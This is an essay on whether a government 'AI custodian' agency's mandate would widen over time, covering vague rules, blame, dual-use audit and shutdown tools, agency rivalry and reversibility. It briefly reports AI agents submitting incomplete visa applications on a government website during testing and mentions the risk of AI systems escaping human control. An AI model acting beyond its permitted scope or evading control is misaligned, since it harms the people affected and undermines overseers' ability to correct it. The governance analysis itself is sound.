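These are good reasons to think a custodian could enforce a vague rule, but weaker reasons to think the rule would keep its meaning. A vague rule is easier to enforce partly because the enforcer can decide what it covers. Published court rulings keep the meaning of fraud fairly stable, but the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models came with nothing similar. Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"* that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

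But judgement can also narrow a mandate. Belfield notes that regulators meant the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations to rise over time, so that it would only ever affect a few frontier systems. The need for judgement allows a custodian to widen its mandate, but something else has to cause it to do so.

### Blame for missed dangers

Blame asymmetry could push an AI custodian's mandate to widen, and even minor incidents can create pressure to do more. During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, cited the episode as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat".

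The obvious objection is that needless controls on AI are unusually visible, as the outcry over the limits on Fable and Mythos showed. Another reader of Hyperdimensional pointed out that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways", because the technology industry has political influence, as teachers' unions do.

But this protection depends on the product already having customers. A custodian that controls training would mostly refuse models that nobody has used. If it stopped a medical model before training began, no patient would know what to complain about, and the developer might keep quiet in the hope of getting its next permit.

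Openly released models, which anyone can download and alter, may have even less protection. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that attackers can strip the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it. They expect national security agencies to easily persuade political leaders that a clampdown is the only choice if a scare comes before the government knows how to evaluate these models. They want the government to build civilian expertise before that happens. A custodian with good tests would raise fewer false alarms, even if people still blamed it unfairly for misses.

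Fear of blame can also make an agency refuse new work, as Hoover's FBI did with drug cases. But an exclusive custodian could not easily say that a dangerous AI system just outside its mandate was another agency's job. It would therefore lack one of the better reasons an agency can have to stay within its mandate.

### Tools with other uses

The custodian would be able to inspect large training runs and switch off AI systems, and it would employ people skilled at finding out what a model can do. Tax inspectors, police forces and intelligence services could all use that kind of help. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a small-scale example, an identity system for AI agents in China that would let an authority trace the person behind an anonymous agent. The paper warns that tracing could drift from court cases into routine administrative surveillance. It raises the same concern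 about the system's power to disable someone's agents, and asks who could order this, under what process, and how the person could appeal.

Engineers can prevent some mission creep by building tools that do only one job. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation, so police would have little use for the records. This kind of limit is stronger than a legal ban on sharing data, because a minister cannot obtain data that the auditor never collected.

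A shutdown power is much harder to limit in this way, because a switch that stops a runaway system will also stop a newspaper's chatbot. Expertise is even harder to limit, since people who can tell whether a model knows how to make a pathogen can probably also tell whether it favours a political party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls technical limits "necessary but not sufficient" and asks for an independent overseer with real power, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published statistics. The premise holds up well, except for data the custodian can do without.

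### Who could say no

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes how little outsiders can learn about the NSA's role in reviewing models. The order of June 2026 does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Even a model's own developers may not learn how it scored if they lack security clearance. Secrecy has a purpose, because a published test would tell adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of 13 October, the administration had not released even the resulting framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

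Developers and rival agencies are better placed to resist, because a developer knows what officials have demanded of it and an agency notices when another takes over its work. In one such rivalry, in June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the American testing centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some of their colleagues were annoyed that the new order gave another group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI spoke up for the centre in talks with the administration.

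The centre lost influence anyway. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the centre was still testing models but had only a peripheral part in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In November the Associated Press found that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader, and its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Spanish version of the report, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

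This is good evidence against the idea that a skilled agency with useful knowledge will always expand. The real officials had work taken away from them instead of seeking more, as the officials Ball imagined did. Yet the government's control over AI models grew during the same months, through the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House. Rivalry between the agencies affected which of them held the new powers but did little to limit those powers. An exclusive custodian would face less of this rivalry, because its founders would have put the relevant powers in one place.

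Industry can't be relied on to oppose a wider mandate either. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that artificial bottlenecks in AI development could concentrate the industry and give companies opportunities for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. A company that already has the custodian's permission to train large models may welcome rules that make permission harder for newcomers to get. Large developers would probably resist a sudden shutdown fiercely but tolerate gradual additions to the rules if they could afford to comply and their smaller competitors couldn't.

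### If dangerous capabilities could be removed cleanly

Suppose engineers could remove any chosen capability from any model without affecting the rest, and anyone could verify the removal with an inexpensive test. No such technique exists, but imagining one helps show how much of the argument depends on technical difficulty.

A list of dangerous capabilities would leave much less to judge. Somebody would still have to decide whether an ability such as finding software flaws belongs on it, since both criminals and the people who defend networks need that ability. But once the list existed, anyone could check whether a given model complied.

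Blame would also fall more evenly on the custodian's refusals and approvals. A developer whose model passed the test could publish the result to show that the custodian had no reason to refuse it. If an attack occurred, the custodian could prove that the model it had approved could not have helped. Judges and legislators who could refuse a wider mandate would also be better informed, because they could see when the custodian was controlling models without any listed capability and would not have to rely on its experts.

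All this depends on outsiders being able to run the test. If the test were classified, only the custodian would know where its mandate ended, so nobody else could tell when it had gone further. A test of whether a model helps with bioweapons might well have to be secret, since a detailed list of what it looks for could help someone build a weapon. One solution would be to let a few independent laboratories with security clearance repeat the test and publish only whether the model passed.

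The custodian's existing tools would be as useful as before, and the removal technique would be a powerful new tool. A government that could verifiably delete knowledge of nerve agents from every model could also delete knowledge of a massacre it wanted people to forget. Perfect separability therefore weakens three of the premises but strengthens the premise that the custodian's tools have other uses.

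A custodian in this imaginary world would find it hard to widen its mandate quietly, but politicians could widen it openly by adding capabilities to the list. Each addition would be easy to make and would probably have a sympathetic justification, as additions to the list of predicate offences for money laundering usually did. Most of the widening would therefore be authorised. People would have less reason to fear secret abuses, but nearly as much reason to fear that many small, reasonable steps would add up to something nobody would have chosen.

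### If they could not be separated at all

Suppose the opposite, that any model good enough to design medicines can also design poisons. The custodian would then have to supervise every such model, but its founding law could still strictly limit its powers. The law might allow it to check only that each model was securely stored and that no user could get recipes for poisons out of it. The law could also give developers a quick appeal to a court, close the custodian after five years unless legislators voted to keep it, and require it to delete its records after a year.

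An AI custodian would cover nearly all advanced AI from the start, but its purposes, its powers and its use of records would not have to widen. The US Census Bureau is somewhat similar, since it questions almost everyone in the country but is allowed to do very little with their answers.

Technical separability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable mandate, but it does make tight limits easier to live with. Without it, an agency with only a few crude powers would block some useful medical research and let some poisons through, and both doctors and police would soon ask for the agency to have more discretion.

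### Somewhat wider, or all of frontier AI

A custodian whose mandate grew from biological to chemical weapons would still be far from controlling all frontier AI. Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the mandate will widen somewhat. The pressures they describe might ease after one or two expansions, for instance once the custodian covered every danger that frightened people.

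The stronger conclusion needs the extra premise that each widening makes the next one easier or more necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that four separate widenings would give the custodian control of all frontier AI, and that at most one can happen in a year. If each has a 5% chance of happening in any year once the previous one has occurred, the probability of all four within 20 years is under 2%. If each widening instead doubles the yearly chance of the next, from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40%, the probability rises to about 22%.

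One widening might make another easier politically, because a custodian with more staff and more companies dependent on its permits has more supporters and fewer open critics. The better-developed reason in the literature is that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

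On this view, the custodian would have to become more invasive just to keep doing its original job. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say that to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict openly released models, then online access to capable ones, and would need lasting authority over what companies may release. New technologies with similar dangers would follow, and the result would look like "a permanent expansion of government powers".

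Perfect separability would not entirely solve this problem, because honest developers could prove that their models are harmless, but somebody who wanted a dangerous model could decline to remove anything. As training became cheaper, the custodian would have to look for such people in more and more places.

Still, Toner's argument does not lead to the stronger conclusion. A custodian that tried to control one fixed ability would extend its oversight from giant data centres to home computers as the ability spread to them. It would watch far more people but would not need to control everything the leading laboratories did. Toner exempts policies aimed at the frontier from her criticism, because only a few organisations can afford to work there. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, which is a large part of MacAskill's case for a monopoly on automating AI research.

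She calls the delay between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an adaptation buffer, and proposes using it to prepare defences such as vaccines and better-protected power grids. A custodian could likewise hold a capability back for a year or two, then drop it from the mandate once it had become cheap. But its officials would have to admit publicly that they could no longer stop something dangerous, and fear of blame makes that difficult.

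Some proposals start with control of all frontier AI. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would create the world's only advanced AI facility and ban such work everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) backs the same consortium along with limits on computing power, which it says would leave the vast majority of AI unhindered. If governments openly founded such a body, its broad mandate would be a deliberate choice. Mission creep would be a concern only if the body expanded its control from advanced AI to ordinary AI.

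### How often a widening is reversed

Predictions that a mandate will widen often leave out the possibility that it will narrow again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a narrow mandate has a 5% chance of widening each year. If nobody ever reverses a widening, the probability that the mandate has widened within 20 years is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Now suppose that a widened mandate also has some yearly chance, r, of returning to its original scope. Let s be the share of time that the mandate spends widened in the long run. Widenings and reversals must eventually balance, so

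(1 − s) × 0.05 = s × r, which gives s = 0.05 / (0.05 + r).

| Yearly chance of reversal | Probability that the mandate is wide after 20 years | Share of time it is wide in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 83% |
| 5% | 44% | 50% |

The yearly chance of widening is the same in every row. Two people could agree on how often agencies expand and still disagree about whether a custodian would usually be narrow, because only one of them thinks expansions last. So the dispute is largely about reversibility, though reversals matter less in the first 20 years than later. This crude model allows only one size of widening and keeps the chances constant, whereas a real widening probably becomes harder to reverse as people get used to it.

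Some reversals have been quick and others slow. Project SHAMROCK ran for 30 years, while the June 2026 controls ended within three weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan give an encouraging example from computing. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations eventually undid the restrictions, and the same technology now protects online banking.

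Critics of encryption controls had advantages that a custodian's critics might lack, because the rules were public and companies wanted to sell the software. AI controls may also be harder to reverse, since relaxing them by mistake could be permanent. A government can impose a control a month late, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A custodian could make this argument, sometimes correctly, against every proposal to narrow its mandate.

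### National and international custodians

A single country can quickly widen or narrow a national custodian's mandate. A president who wanted to use the custodian against opponents would need only domestic accomplices, but voters and courts could also remove any added powers. An international custodian would be harder to capture but also harder to correct, because citizens could not vote its leaders out and most governments would have only a small say.

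MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because each member will fear that another may take over, and so will insist on checks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty and design meant to build such checks into the hardware. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that a stolen part would be unusable and six of the nine would be needed to unlock the whole.

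These devices would protect the other members against the United States better than a promise could. They do less to keep the mandate narrow, because an agreement to widen it would not trigger them. All nine governments might want the project to look for tax evasion, for example. The draft is only an interim arrangement, though, and requires a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A fixed date to renegotiate gives critics a chance to object, but the draft does not specify what happens if the members can't agree by then.

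### A custodian that builds AI

MacAskill's project would also develop advanced AI, so unlike an inspector, it would earn money from its own models while deciding what competitors could train. If a company outside the project built a cheaper model, the project's staff might sincerely come to believe the model was dangerous. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over reactors.

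Another danger, which has no close precedent, is that a custodian whose own AI systems did most of its work would need fewer people, so fewer could refuse an order or go to a newspaper. The history of intelligence agencies suggests that secret expansions come to light mainly because an insider talks or an outsider gets hold of the files. This danger is conjecture, but it follows from the custodian's purpose, since the better it became at automating skilled work, the less it would depend on its staff's cooperation.

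*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, recommends that the project's board set firm limits on the authority of its AI systems and increase oversight as those systems speed up the project's research. These measures would help if the board wanted to keep the project within its mandate. Stopping a board that wanted to widen the mandate would require an outside check, and the simplest is to have somebody else build the AI.

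### When a wider mandate is the right response

Suppose governments set up a custodian to prevent engineered pandemics, and five years later AI systems begin to improve their successors with almost no human help. Many people who supported the original mandate would think it absurd for the custodian to ignore this. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become "increasingly necessary" as systems improve. If they are right, a mandate that never changed would gradually stop protecting people.

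Belfield's plan for regulating frontier AI shows how a government could widen a mandate openly. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. If the risks grew, regulators could require a risk assessment, and later advance approval for each run. In a second series of steps, companies would start by sharing test results and eventually need official permission to release a model. Because Belfield lists these steps beforehand, people can object to the last one before accepting the first.

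He also expects existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" to close loopholes. This gives him hope that international control of AI could develop from modest beginnings. Critics such as Ball expect much the same process and dread it. He and these critics disagree less about how institutions behave than about whether most of the AI that a wider mandate would cover is dangerous.

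Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who propose unusual powers over AI to say in advance where they would stop. Supporters of a custodian could answer by writing into its charter what evidence would justify adding a danger to its list and how long an emergency addition could last without a vote. The charter could also say what would remove a danger from the list, such as a good vaccine, or a capability so widespread that controlling it no longer protects anyone. Without a way to remove old dangers, even a custodian that made only justified additions would end up with a broad mandate.
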